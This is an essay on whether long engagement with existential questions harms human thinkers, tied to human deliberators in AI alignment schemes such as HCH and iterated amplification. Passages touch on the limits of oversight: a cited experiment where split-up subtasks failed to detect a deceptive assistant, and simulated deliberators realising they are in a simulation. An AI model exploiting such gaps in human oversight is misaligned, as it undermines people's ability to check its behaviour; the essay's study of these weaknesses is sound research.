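# Distress from sustained engagement with existential and philosophical questions

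## The worry and the terms it uses

Some people who think for a long time about death, the meaning of life, the reality of the world or the end of humanity become anxious, detached, guilt-ridden or depressed. Clinicians and philosophy teachers both meet such people. This distress has also become a practical concern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Several alignment proposals would get trustworthy answers to very hard questions by repeatedly asking one person, or many copies of one person.

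Picture that human being, and call him Hugh. He sits in a quiet room with a computer. The first question asks how likely human extinction is, the next whether anything matters, and the one after that what to do about a choice with a tiny chance of infinitely good or infinitely bad results. Then more of the same arrive, thousands of times. In *implementing our considered judgment*, an early sketch of such a scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a program predicts the person's answer 99% of the time and asks for his help the other 1%. A system that handles 500,000 questions would still send 5,000 of them to Hugh. At two days each, that is about 27 years of work. (Christiano notes that similar tricks could lighten the load further.)

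Would Hugh be all right? And if he weren't, would his answers get worse?

### Why anyone would build this

Nobody has managed to write down what people value in a form that a machine could follow. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay on the machine learning approach to alignment, therefore treats data from humans about their values as the most important data. People can supply this data quickly for everyday matters, but most have no settled answer to the most serious questions, and a hasty answer could do harm.

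One response is to aim the AI at the answer a person would reach under better conditions. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the approach its usual name and describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of listing the values directly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a compact version. For any possible world w,

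U(w) = how good a person would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection,

and the AI should pick the action with the highest expected U. All the difficulty now sits in the words "idealized process of reflection".

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define that process precisely. His proposal places a simulated human in a hypothetical setting with powerful resources and adopts whatever values they eventually settle on. He didn't think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Part of the attraction was that people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to the simulated human, who would have more time but would face all the hard questions at once.

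### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's later schemes cut the long reflection into short pieces. In *implementing our considered judgment* he imagines receiving a question and spending a few days on it with his ordinary tools and an oracle. The oracle answers any further question with whatever he would have concluded if he had started with that question. He describes this as "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with only the question and the oracle changed. If J is the oracle and R[Q, J] is his answer to question Q when he can call J, then J captures his considered judgment when J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every Q, that is, when another round of reflection would not change any answer.

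HCH is the tidier successor. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the acronym contains itself. Christiano set it out under his forum name, as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that he had first published in 2016:

1. Hugh has a question-answering machine.
2. Given a question, the machine answers exactly as Hugh would.
3. The Hugh whom the machine imitates has the same machine, so he can consult a further Hugh, who can consult another, and so on.

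Christiano calls this the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and adds that it has plenty of problems.

It isn't obvious that the process ever gets anywhere. If every Hugh passes his question along unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of Hughs in which nobody does any work. A commenter on the post, Vaniver, describes a rule that avoids this. Hugh answers whatever he can answer himself. When a question is too complicated he splits it, sends each part to a separate copy, and combines the replies. With extinction as the question, the top of the tree might look like this:

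- How likely is human extinction this century? (Hugh)
  - How likely is it through nuclear war? (copy A)
  - How likely is it through an engineered pandemic? (copy B)
  - How likely is it through AI? (copy C)
    - How soon could AI systems run the economy without people? (copy Ca)
    - Would such systems want to harm people? (copy Cb)
    - Could people stop them? (copy Cc)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A reports 1%, B reports 2% and C reports 5%. If Hugh treats the three dangers as independent, he gets 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 8%. Now suppose that copy C spent the day frightened and reported 20% instead. Hugh is calm, but he sees only C's number and not its fear, so he does the same calculation and gets about 22%.

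These trees can become enormous. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a tree could do with 10 levels, 10 queries per person and one day of thinking each. paulfchristiano guessed that it could roughly make the step from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus. If the person at the top counts as the first level, the full tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 days of thought. That is about three million years, and the same man lives each day of it from the same starting point.

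No one can run the full process, because it has no limit on the number of copies. Real versions would approximate it, for instance with an algorithm that predicts what Hugh would say. The best-known training method of this kind is iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes it as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Here, a "deliberator" is a living person, a simulated copy of a person, or a model imitating a person, who has to think about a question and answer it. A "reset" means ending a deliberator's episode and starting the next one from the same saved state, with no memory of the last.

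Splitting a question among copies doesn't always produce harmless pieces. Most of the work in the tree might be dull, and copies near the bottom might only look up a birth rate or check a sum, which seems unlikely to upset anyone. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some subtasks of a hard, fuzzy task will be fuzzy themselves and still require judgment. The pieces can also lose the point of the whole. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception, because the pieces brought out what a conversation was about and not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. "Does anything matter?" seems similarly hard to split, so at least one copy in the tree would probably have to face the whole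 question.

That person's state of mind matters because the schemes depend heavily on it. Christiano hopes that practical versions of HCH will stay true to the human's enlightened judgment "at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise". He also concedes that a four-year-old with the same oracle would still have unreasonable views on political economy, and that an adult with only a few seconds per question would do no better. The process amplifies whatever competence the person already has. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, current oversight protocols assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes some protocols that go further and treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. Under that rule, a panicky answer from Hugh would count as correct. The paper's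 own approach allows for some human error, since its guarantees depend on an explicit limit on how often the human carries out a check incorrectly.

### Suffering, disorder and unreliable answers

People who worry about Hugh often fail to distinguish three risks: he might suffer, he might develop a diagnosable disorder, or his answers might become unreliable. Here, a person's answers are "reliable" if they are as good as those he would give when calm and well, whether or not he is suffering. The comparison is with the same person because nobody has an answer key for questions like these. Someone who changes his mind after finding a good argument has not become unreliable, since reliability depends on the quality of his answers and not their content.

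Any of the three can occur alone. Imagine three people whom a researcher asks for the chance of human extinction this century.

Ana cries on the way home and sleeps badly for two nights. Her estimate is 4%, and she gives the same reasons and takes the same care as she would have in a good week. She suffers, but she has no disorder and her answer is sound.

Ben has obsessive-compulsive disorder. He spends an hour and a half every morning checking the stove and the locks, which is enough time to support a diagnosis. The checking stopped bothering him long ago. It has nothing to do with extinction, and his estimate of that risk is as good as it ever was.

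Carla was up until four with a new theory of history that seems to explain everything, and she feels wonderful. She writes down 90% and skips the steps in between. Of the three, only she gives an answer that should worry the researcher, though nobody would diagnose a disorder from one night of enthusiasm.

Each kind of trouble requires different evidence. A survey of how anxious people feel is relevant to Ana's, and a count of diagnoses is relevant to Ben's, but learning about Carla's requires comparing answers. The obvious safeguard, asking deliberators how they feel, would detect Ana's trouble and miss Carla's. Suffering still matters for its own sake, and if simulated copies can feel anything, a tree with a billion days in it could contain a great deal of suffering. That concern is separate from whether the tree gives bad advice.

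### The questions and the kinds of distress

The questions differ as well, and there is no reason to assume that they all do the same thing to people.

- Mortality: what it means that one will die, and that everyone else will.
- Meaning: whether anything matters, or whether anything is right or wrong. Moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think or feel, belongs here.
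- Reality: whether the world, other minds or one's own self are what they seem.
- Unlimited moral stakes: what to do when an outcome might be infinitely good or bad. Expected value multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability, and any probability above zero, however small, times infinity is still infinity. One far-fetched possibility can then outweigh every ordinary duty.
- AI catastrophe: how likely AI is to kill or disempower humanity, and what to do about it. Unlike most of the others, this question turns partly on evidence, may come with a date attached, and may leave the person feeling that they ought to act.

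Whether the world is real is a practical question for a deliberator inside one of these schemes. If a simulated Hugh suspected that he was in a simulation, he would be right. Christiano considers a version in which the questions arrive as random strings, and asks what a person would do if 100,000 coin flips spelled out a sensible question about scientific method. The person might correctly infer that something fishy was going on, and Christiano thinks their behaviour after that would be hard to predict and essentially impossible to test.

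Some of the distress is plain anxiety or low mood, but some takes more specific forms. Rumination is repetitive, passive thinking about a problem or about one's own distress that does not lead to a decision. Other people can mistake it for diligence, especially when the person's job is to think. An existential obsession is an unwanted, recurring doubt about existence, reality, death or free will that drives compulsive attempts to resolve it. Scrupulosity is an obsessive fear of having sinned or acted wrongly, and it comes with compulsive checking, confession or reassurance seeking. In depersonalization a person feels detached from themselves, and in derealization the surrounding world feels unreal. In both, the person knows that this is a feeling. Someone who has been convinced by an argument that the world is a simulation does not necessarily have either.

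The term "moral distress" comes from the study of work rather than illness. It originally meant the distress of people who believe they know the right action but are prevented from taking it. Later definitions are broader. A deliberator who becomes convinced that disaster is near, but can only type an answer and wait for the next question, might fit the original sense quite well.

### Where the disagreement lies

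On the exposure account, dwelling on existential and philosophical questions itself causes distress and damages judgment. On the vulnerability account, the causes are predisposition, circumstances and style of thinking, and the question mostly supplies the content. For example, a person prone to obsessive doubt will doubt something, which may happen to be free will. In practice, choosing a steady, healthy Hugh only delays the harm if the exposure account is right, whereas choosing him well and giving him decent conditions solves most of the problem if the vulnerability account is right.

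According to the exposure account, the distress changes the answers. The account could be right about the suffering but wrong about its effect on judgment, in which case Hugh would be more like Ana than like copy C. The direction of any change matters too. Fear might raise an estimate of extinction risk, while numbness or a wish to be done with the subject might lower it. A designer who knew which to expect could at least try to correct for it.

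According to the reset argument, distress can't build up in deliberators who live briefly and then start again from the same saved state. This is plausible if the harm comes from months of brooding, but much less so if a single question can badly upset someone by the first afternoon, because every copy given that question would then go through the same distress.

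## The view that dwelling on such questions damages the thinker

The philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill and the novelist Leo Tolstoy each described an experience consistent with the exposure account, in which a large question, or too much thinking about such questions, left him unable to go on as before.

In "Conclusion of this book", the last section of Book I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asks what grounds he has for believing anything. He has already concluded that the tie between a cause and its effect lies "merely in ourselves", as a habit of mind. He also thinks that reason, if it follows only its own rules, "entirely subverts itself" and leaves no evidence for any proposition. He remarks that such refined arguments hardly influence anyone, but then retracts this because staring at the contradictions has "heated my brain". He is ready to reject all belief,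 and no opinion looks more probable to him than any other.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume says that reason can't relieve the melancholy his philosophical speculations cause, but ordinary distractions can. He eats, plays backgammon and talks with friends, and after three or four hours the speculations look "so cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he can't face them and is ready to burn his books. Later, when he tires of company, he grows curious again and returns to the same arguments in a different mood.

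This is a polished piece of philosophical writing, and Hume may have heightened the drama. *A Letter to a Physician*, which he drafted in 1734, is plainer and in some ways more worrying. In it he recalls that at about eighteen he discovered "a new scene of thought" and dropped everything else for it. After some very happy months, his enthusiasm vanished around September 1729. He had also been "continually fortifying" himself "with reflections against death, and poverty, and shame, and pain". He thought such reflections helped people with active lives, but that in solitude they had only worn him out. His doctor laughed, told him he had "the disease of the learned", and put him on bitters, pills, riding and a pint of claret a day.

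More than four years later, Hume still couldn't follow a train of thought without repeated breaks. But he ate and slept well, denied being in low spirits, and reported that the people he lived with saw no change in his mood. Asking him how he felt would not have revealed the problem, and the same is true of Carla. He planned to join a merchant in Bristol because he had found that "business and diversion" did him good. He may never have sent the letter, according to *David Hume and the ‘Disease of the Learned’* (2020), and his career flourished afterwards. He also had palpitations and spots on his fingers, so a physical illness might explain part of his difficulties.

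### Mill and Tolstoy

Mill's father brought him up to be a reformer, and until he was twenty Mill assumed that reforming the world would make him happy. In *Autobiography*, he describes asking himself in the autumn of 1826 whether it would be a great joy to him if every change in institutions and opinions he was working for could happen at that instant. His answer was "No!", and he seemed to have "nothing left to live for".

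A deliberator under indirect normativity would face much the same question, since his task is to picture a finished world and judge how good it is.

A night's sleep didn't help, and his gloom deepened for some months. Mill kept working out of habit and even gave speeches at his debating society, though he later remembered almost nothing of that year's debates. He blamed his training in analysis, because he thought the habit of taking ideas apart dissolved the link his teachers had built, through praise and blame, between pleasure and the good of mankind. He told himself he couldn't bear it for more than a year. After about half that time he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy whose father has just died promises to be everything to his family. Mill cried, and was relieved that he could still feel something. He had relapses, some lasting many months,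 before Wordsworth's poems, which he first read properly in the autumn of 1828, helped him out of the depression for good.

John Stuart Mill's mental crisis is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. He was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself whether achieving all his aims would make him happy. He also thought that analysis wears away the feelings only when a person cultivates nothing else, and after reading Wordsworth he decided that with the right cultivation of the feelings there was "nothing to dread" from it.

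Tolstoy's case is better evidence, because he had little else to be unhappy about. When the trouble he describes in *A Confession* began, he was famous, not yet fifty, fond of his wife and children, and the owner of a growing estate. He could keep up with the peasants at mowing and do mental work for eight or ten hours at a stretch. Then he began to ask himself, "What is it for? What does it lead to?" At first he thought the questions childish and assumed he could answer them whenever he found the time, but they kept coming back. While planning his estate, he would think of his 6,000 desyatinas of land (about 16,000 acres) and 300 horses and wonder, what then? Eventually he could think of nothing worth wanting, and he took precautions against killing himself.

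He looked for the answer in every branch of knowledge, as a conscientious deliberator would, and had scholars to help him. The search made his despair worse. He could not go back to not having asked, because "one cannot cease to know what one does know". He thought about suicide almost constantly for a year, and he describes about three years of searching. He recovered too gradually to say when it happened. Over about two years he got to know peasants, pilgrims and other working believers, and came to share their faith in God.

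Tolstoy had fallen ill once before, "mentally rather than physically", before his marriage, worn out partly by trying to work out how to teach people without knowing what to teach. He credits family life with then keeping the question of life's meaning away for fifteen years. He was well while he wasn't asking it, which fits the view that dwelling on such questions does harm, but the pattern would also fit a man who was prone to such crises.

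Mill and Tolstoy both seem to have wrongly generalized from their own lives to life itself. Mill felt that "the flaw in my life, must be a flaw in life itself". Tolstoy later decided that his answer had been correct about his own idle, privileged life but wrong about life in general. It would be bad for Hugh to make the same mistake if a designer were using his judgment to decide what a good future looks like for everyone.

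Three memoirs can't show how common this distress is, because people who wondered about the meaning of life without becoming distressed mostly didn't write books about it. The memoirs do show that very capable people can become distressed in this way, and that none of these three writers recovered by finding a better argument.

### Why attention itself might do harm

Existential psychotherapy, which treats some distress as a response to the basic conditions of human life, has an explanation for cases like these. Much of that explanation goes back to the Protestant theologian Paul Tillich. In *The Courage to Be* (1952), he distinguishes anxiety about fate and death, about emptiness and meaninglessness, and about guilt and condemnation. He holds that all three belong "to existence as such" and don't come from an abnormal state of mind. On this view, Hugh would have them even if he were perfectly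 healthy.

Tillich thinks most people still get through the day because a society's shared structures of meaning, power, belief and order keep anxiety "bound within a protective system". People inside the system remain anxious but have familiar ways of dealing with it. The anxiety becomes widespread when these structures break down, as Tillich thinks they did at the ends of antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern period.

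Tillich was describing whole societies. The exposure account also requires that one person can dismantle the system for himself by examining it hard enough. Tolstoy seems to have done this. Family and art had protected him for years, but each stopped protecting him once he asked what it was for.

The psychiatrist Irvin Yalom made a similar scheme usable in the clinic. Schnipke and MacKay summarize the four themes of his 1980 textbook *Existential Psychotherapy* as death, freedom, isolation and meaning, and report that many therapists now accept them. Yalom describes two basic defences against the fear of death: a belief that one is special, so that death somehow won't apply, and trust in an ultimate rescuer. Psychological trouble can follow when either breaks down. If he is right, a month of questions about mortality would strain both.

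Tillich's theory also suggests how the distress could affect a thinker's answers. According to EBSCO's summary, nobody can endure the threat of nonbeing for more than a moment, so the mind turns anxiety into fear, which has a particular object. In a lecture, Tillich called this an advantage humans have over other living beings, because a person can fight a fear courageously. It could be a liability for a forecaster, though. If Hugh feels a dread with no object after a morning of thinking about mortality, and his next question concerns engineered pandemics, he has a motive to find them frightening.

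The theory that sustained attention to existential questions removes a defence rests on philosophy and clinical experience; randomized experiments on reminders of death came later. Tillich's and Yalom's lists of existential concerns both omit doubt about whether the world is real, so the theory does little to explain the distress Hume describes in the *Treatise*. Neither man advised people to avoid these questions. Tillich wanted them to find courage, and Yalom thought that awareness of death could help people change and grow. Someone can accept the theory and still think that most people are better off after losing the defence.

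### Human safety problems

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, reached a similar worry from machine learning. His argument doesn't depend on anyone feeling anxious.

A machine learning system may fail badly on inputs outside the range of its training examples. Researchers call such a change of inputs a distributional shift. Systems also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has searched for because they cause failure, such as a photograph with tiny changes that make an image classifier name the wrong animal. Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. People formed their values in a narrow range of familiar situations, and he came to suspect that they behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. He calls the human versions of these problems "human safety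 problems".

Even a well-meaning AI could push people out of the region. It might give them new powers faster than they could mature morally, or produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even trying to work out what people most want could amount to searching for adversarial examples.

Sending Hugh thousands of strange questions somewhat resembles that search. Suppose, for illustration, that his judgment fails on one question in 1,000. In a batch of 5,000, he would fail on about five, and the chance of at least one failure would be above 99%.

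One commenter asked what it could mean for values to fail, since there is nothing to check them against except the person's own values. Wei Dai admitted he had no formal answer. His intuition was that people's verdicts become more or less random outside the familiar region, and that it would be wrong to treat random verdicts as what someone really values. The difficulty also affects the definition of reliability used here, which compares Hugh with himself when calm and well. That comparison can reveal damage from distress, but not errors on a question so alien that a calm Hugh would get it wrong too.

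Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly. He described his disagreement with Wei Dai as mild and quantitative, about how important and tractable this problem is compared with other problems.

A sharper dispute concerned which part of a person to trust. Wei Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among humans' built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter felt instead that reflection can lead people in dangerous directions and that gut instinct keeps it in check. On this view, if a grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, people reject that conclusion by gut instinct.

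Wei Dai replied that intuitions also come from a narrow set of cases. For example, if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, the player would have no instincts shaped by similar cases to help decide whether switching it off was permissible. Leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, because it could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere. He came to think that intuition and explicit reasoning should check each other, but warned that both can be wrong in the same direction, or that a person can be confident enough in one to override the other.

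The memoirs give the commenter some support. Tolstoy found the rational case against living convincing but didn't act on it, and he credits this to a force he could only call "a consciousness of life". Hume also saw that trusting every suggestion of the imagination leads to believing absurdities, while trusting only reason leads to believing nothing, and he knew of no rule for choosing between them.

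Wei Dai proposed relying on idealized people, such as simulated humans who live with others in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Another researcher objected that sheltered people may judge badly because they lack certain experiences. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. Christiano answered that idealized people can choose any experience they think would improve their views. He granted that idealization might disturb them in other ways, for example if they concluded that they were in a simulation. Wei Dai added that idealized people, unlike real people, wouldn't have to face strange new inputs before they were ready, and the objector withdrew the point.

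This is a good answer if people can tell when they are ready, but Tolstoy thought his questions were childish, and Mill apparently saw no danger in asking his. Hugh has even less protection, because in the schemes that worry people he doesn't choose his questions.

### What the account predicts

If the exposure account is right, distress should rise with exposure, even in people who were healthy at the start. Of two similar groups, the one that spends longer on these questions should end up more anxious, detached or depressed, and its answers should also get worse.

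The account is less clear about what counts as exposure. If Hume's experience in the *Treatise* is typical, the danger comes from thinking for hours without a break, and an evening with friends is enough to relieve the distress. Tolstoy had a large family, an estate and plenty of physical work, but his questions kept coming back, so for someone like him the total time spent on them might matter more than the breaks. Mill's distress followed a single question, so long exposure may not be necessary.

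## The view that the person and the way of thinking matter more than the question

The vulnerability account starts from the observation that many people, some of them professionally, think about death and the meaning of life for decades without breaking down. It holds that Tolstoy's question was dangerous to him because of his temperament, his circumstances or the way he tried to answer it, and that someone else could have asked it every day without harm. The account also easily explains why some patients doubt that the world is real without ever having read philosophy, and it allows that ordinary causes such as job stress may explain distress among people who work on AI risk.

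### Who takes up these questions

A survey could find that depression is twice as common among people who read philosophy as among people who don't, even if the reading did no harm. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are prone to depression (all the numbers here are invented), and that 40% of them take up philosophy, compared with 10% of the others. Over the next few years, 30% of the prone people and 5% of the others become depressed, whether or not they read philosophy.

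| | Prone | Not prone | Become depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (160) | 80 | 80 | 28 (17.5%) |
| Non-readers (840) | 120 | 720 | 72 (8.6%) |

The readers have twice the rate of depression, and philosophy caused none of it.

Something like this does seem to happen. In the summer of 2010, Campbell and Wang asked Princeton's whole incoming class what they expected to study and which disorders had occurred in their families (*Familial Linkage between Neuropsychiatric Disorders and Intellectual Interests*, 2012). Of 1,313 students, 1,077 replied. Compared with students planning to study science, engineering or mathematics, those planning to study the humanities had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting major depression in the family and about 2.8 times the odds of reporting bipolar disorder. The students hadn't started university yet, and their reading could not have caused a grandparent's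 depression.

This evidence is indirect. Only 149 of the students were heading for the humanities, which cover a lot besides existential questions. Students could include themselves when reporting depression in their family, and people drawn to the humanities may be readier to notice or mention a relative's depression. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to assume that coursework is responsible when *The Relationship of Undergraduate Major and Housing with Depression in Undergraduate Students* links arts and humanities majors with major depression at one university. *Anxiety and Depression in a Non-Clinical Sample of Young Polish Adults* cites a result in which depression correlated at 0.25 with searching for meaning and at −0.53 with having it. The same caution applies there, because people may start searching for meaning when their lives have stopped feeling meaningful.

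Following people over time is a better test. *Longitudinal Associations of Experiential and Reflective Dimensions of Meaning in Life* (Anoschin, Zürn and Remmers, 2024) surveyed German speakers online about how much they reflected on meaning and how depressed they were, then surveyed them again six months later. Reflection at the start correlated at 0.15 with depression at the end. But in the planned analysis of 388 people, the link shrank to a standardized coefficient of 0.03 after adjusting for initial depression and was no longer statistically significant. An unplanned analysis of all 538 people who returned, which also adjusted for how meaningful they found their lives, gave a significant coefficient of 0.085. At that size, someone who reflects one standard deviation more than average would end up less than half a point worse on a 24-point depression scale.

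So if ordinary reflection on meaning does harm, the average harm over six months looks tiny, though Hugh's reflection would not be ordinary. People who were more depressed at the start did not reflect more on meaning six months later, which doesn't fit the selection explanation so well. Low mood may not lead people to philosophize, even if a lifelong temperament does.

### "Why" thinking and "how" thinking

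People with the same temperament can respond differently to a low mood, and the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema built her response styles theory on this difference. In her theory, as described in *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (Watkins, 2008), some people habitually ruminate on a low mood. Low mood already makes sad memories and pessimistic beliefs easier to bring to mind. Rumination strengthens that effect, the gloomy thoughts lower the mood further, and the person gets worse at solving the original problem. Nolen-Hoeksema's questionnaire asks how often people think things like "Why do I always react this way?" when they are sad. Their answers stay fairly stable over time, so a designer choosing a Hugh can test for this habit.

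Watkins thought the theory left out the fact that people sometimes benefit from thinking about bad things repeatedly. A pessimistic student, for example, may imagine every way an exam could go wrong and then prepare for each. He proposed that the effect depends largely on how abstract the thinking is. In abstract thinking, people ask why something happened and what it means, while in concrete thinking they ask how it happened and what to do next. In his review, he found that abstract thinking about unpleasant subjects tends to have worse results. One likely reason is overgeneralization, such as concluding "I am worthless" from a single failure. Mill and Tolstoy both overgeneralized in a similar way.

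The review also reports a finding that supports the vulnerability account. Experiments repeatedly found that people who weren't already low had no worse mood or thinking after being led to ruminate than after being distracted.

Later experiments assigned people to think either abstractly or concretely. White and Wild (2016), in *“Why” or “How”*, showed 50 healthy adults film of real accidents and violence. They trained 26 of them, chosen at random, to think about why such things happen, what they mean about the world, and what if it happened to their own family. The other 24 learned to attend to what they could see and hear, the order of events, and what needed to happen next. Average distress in response to a test film rose by about 16 points out of 100 from before training to after it in the abstract group, but did not rise in the concrete group. Over the following week, the abstract group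 also had more intrusive memories of the films (a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). Picturing your own family in a car crash might be upsetting in either mode, so abstract thinking may not explain the whole difference.

In *Why is rumination unhelpful in adolescents?*, Leigh, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied pupils' answers as well as their feelings. They gave London pupils aged 11 to 16 eight minutes of practice in abstract or concrete thinking, and told them to keep thinking that way during a task. In the first experiment, 95 pupils planned how to solve four social problems, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. The concrete group averaged about 19 steps and the abstract group about 15, and the concrete group's solutions were also more effective. In the second experiment, 81 pupils listed things that might happen to them over the next week, the next year and the next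 five to ten years. The abstract group listed more bad events than the concrete group, but about as many good ones.

Changes in sadness didn't explain either result. The way of thinking changed people's answers without a matching change in how they felt, which is closer to Carla's trouble than to Ana's. A forecaster in a "why" frame of mind might find disasters easier to think of, yet still report feeling fine.

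These two papers support the account's claim about thinking style but weaken its claim about predisposition. White and Wild excluded anyone with a mental health problem. Leigh and colleagues expected abstract thinking to hurt only pupils with many depressive symptoms, but it had much the same effect on those with few. Neither team included an untrained group, so concrete thinking may have helped more than abstract thinking hurt. In the first London experiment, the abstract group was also at a disadvantage because it had to keep asking "why" during a task that called for "how".

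The effect on mood is less consistent than the effect on thinking. Heinzel (2021), in *Investigating different forms of rumination in obsessive-compulsive disorder and anger*, describes several experiments in which abstract rumination made people feel worse and several in which it made no difference. In her own experiment, 120 people ruminated about something that had made them angry, once in each mode, and the two modes affected their mood similarly.

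### Questions that are abstract by nature

White and Wild told the abstract group to focus on, among other things, "What it means about the world". Hugh's job is more or less to do the same. If abstract thinking about unpleasant things causes the harm, then many philosophical questions are harmful because they require that kind of thinking, and the vulnerability account becomes harder to distinguish from the exposure account.

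A defender of the account can say that people can work on an abstract subject in a concrete way. Hugh could take an argument that nothing matters and ask which premise is weakest, what would follow if it failed, and what to read next. Like splitting a question among copies, this works better for questions about extinction than for questions about meaning. Someone could fully answer a concrete question such as "What would I do differently tomorrow if nothing mattered?" and still not know whether anything matters.

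Motive might matter too. Watkins describes a distinction by the psychologists Trapnell and Campbell between rumination, prompted by threats and losses, and reflection, prompted by curiosity and enjoyment of philosophical thinking. Only rumination was supposed to make people ill, but reflection isn't reliably safe either. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* cites a large community study in which people who scored higher on a measure of reflection were more likely to think about suicide a year later. That measure concerns reflection on one's own low mood, so the finding may not apply to someone who enjoys reading about free will.

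A designer also shouldn't want to train all the abstraction out of Hugh. If he only ever asked "what next?", he might be calm but bad at his job. In *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete*, Grossmann, Peetz and colleagues (2024) studied 1,151 people in North America and the UK as they reflected on conflicts and other social difficulties. Both abstract and concrete thinking were associated with wiser reasoning, which here included admitting the limits of one's knowledge and considering other points of view. People who switched between the two scored higher still. These are correlations, and the researchers tried to shift people's mode of thinking in a pilot study but failed.

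### Whether people can learn to be calm

Epicurus would have rejected the exposure account, because he prescribed repeated thinking about death as a treatment for distress. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, from around 300 BC, he argues that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, and that death is the end of sensation. He concludes that death can't harm us, because it isn't here while we exist, and we don't exist once it is. He told Menoeceus to practise this and related thoughts day and night, alone and with a like-minded friend, until nothing could disturb him awake or asleep.

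The Roman poet Lucretius, his follower, added an argument from symmetry in *On the Nature of Things*. Nobody suffered during the wars that took place before they were born, and the time after death will be just the same for us. He also describes a rich man who rushes from his town house to his country villa and straight back again, trying to get away from himself. Lucretius thinks the man is miserable because he has never understood what is wrong with him, and that he should drop everything and study the nature of things. (Saint Jerome wrote, more than four centuries later, that Lucretius went mad from a love potion and killed himself. Few scholars believe it.)

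Epicurus's arguments don't address every fear of death. Many people fear death because of what they will miss, not because they expect it to hurt. The arguments also offer little comfort to someone worried about their children, or about everyone. Hume's own reflections on death hadn't helped him, but he had reflected alone, while Epicurus advised doing it in company.

In "The Absurd" (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that the usual reasons for despairing over meaninglessness are bad ones. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. Being small and short-lived isn't a good reason either, since a pointless life would be just as pointless if it lasted forever or filled the universe. Nagel thinks life is absurd because we can't avoid taking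 it seriously, and we also can't avoid being able to step back and see that whatever we take seriously is open to doubt. He doesn't think this calls for distress, because if nothing matters, that doesn't matter either, and we can meet it with "irony instead of heroism or despair".

But Nagel also concedes that people return from this kind of doubt through habit, without having answered it. He says that if someone tried to live by reason alone, their beliefs would collapse in what he calls a form of madness. If a person loses the habit of taking life for granted, reasoning won't restore it. Hume similarly wrote that reason could not dispel his doubts, but that playing backgammon and spending time with friends did.

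Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI is on course to end the world, but he claims that calm is still possible. In his late 2025 essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he gives three reasons why he hasn't gone mad over it. He considers going mad as the world ends a cliché, and as an author he declines to write himself that way. He also doesn't think the end of the world is about him, and he simply decided to stay sane.

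He explains the decision with the example of getting out of bed. When he pictures himself getting up, the picture feels like a prediction, but it works as a plan that his body carries out. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that anyone would crack under this much strain are accidentally making the same kind of plan, so he refuses to make it. He says this isn't lying to himself about what will happen, and he doesn't apply it to everything. A hand on a hot stove hurts whatever the person expects, and someone whose brain chemistry has gone wrong may need medication.

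Yudkowsky doubts that many readers can copy him, and some of the replies support his doubt. One commenter had asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic, and two weeks later she thanked them for helping to cure her. The commenter still expected such advice to be useless to more than 95% of people in her position. Another commenter slept badly when he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, before bed. He didn't make the connection until his girlfriend suggested that the book might be the reason. He hadn't been casting himself in a dramatic role, and he slept fine once he stopped reading it, which gives some support to the exposure account.

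Kaj Sotala, in reply, thinks people struggle with the end of the world because it is so far outside anything they have dealt with that they no longer know what a sane response would be. Someone who has always found meaning in leaving a mark on the world can refuse to scream and still have no idea what to do with their life. One answer in the thread was a "base plan" of "Stay still, die quietly", which is already better than going crazy and can be replaced when someone thinks of a better plan.

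That is a reasonable answer about behaviour, but it is not much use to a deliberator, whose task is to find the better plan. Sotala's point resembles Wei Dai's worry about judgment outside familiar situations, and it applies even to someone who is calm. Hugh could master all three of Yudkowsky's methods and still give a worthless answer, however composed and well organized it was.

### Choosing and training Hugh

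If the vulnerability account is right, screening and training should remove most of the risk. If healthy people were randomly assigned to spend months studying either these questions or tax law, the two groups should do about equally well. People's history and habits of thought should predict distress better than the hours they spend on the questions. Taking the questions away from a vulnerable person shouldn't help for long, because they would soon find something else to brood about.

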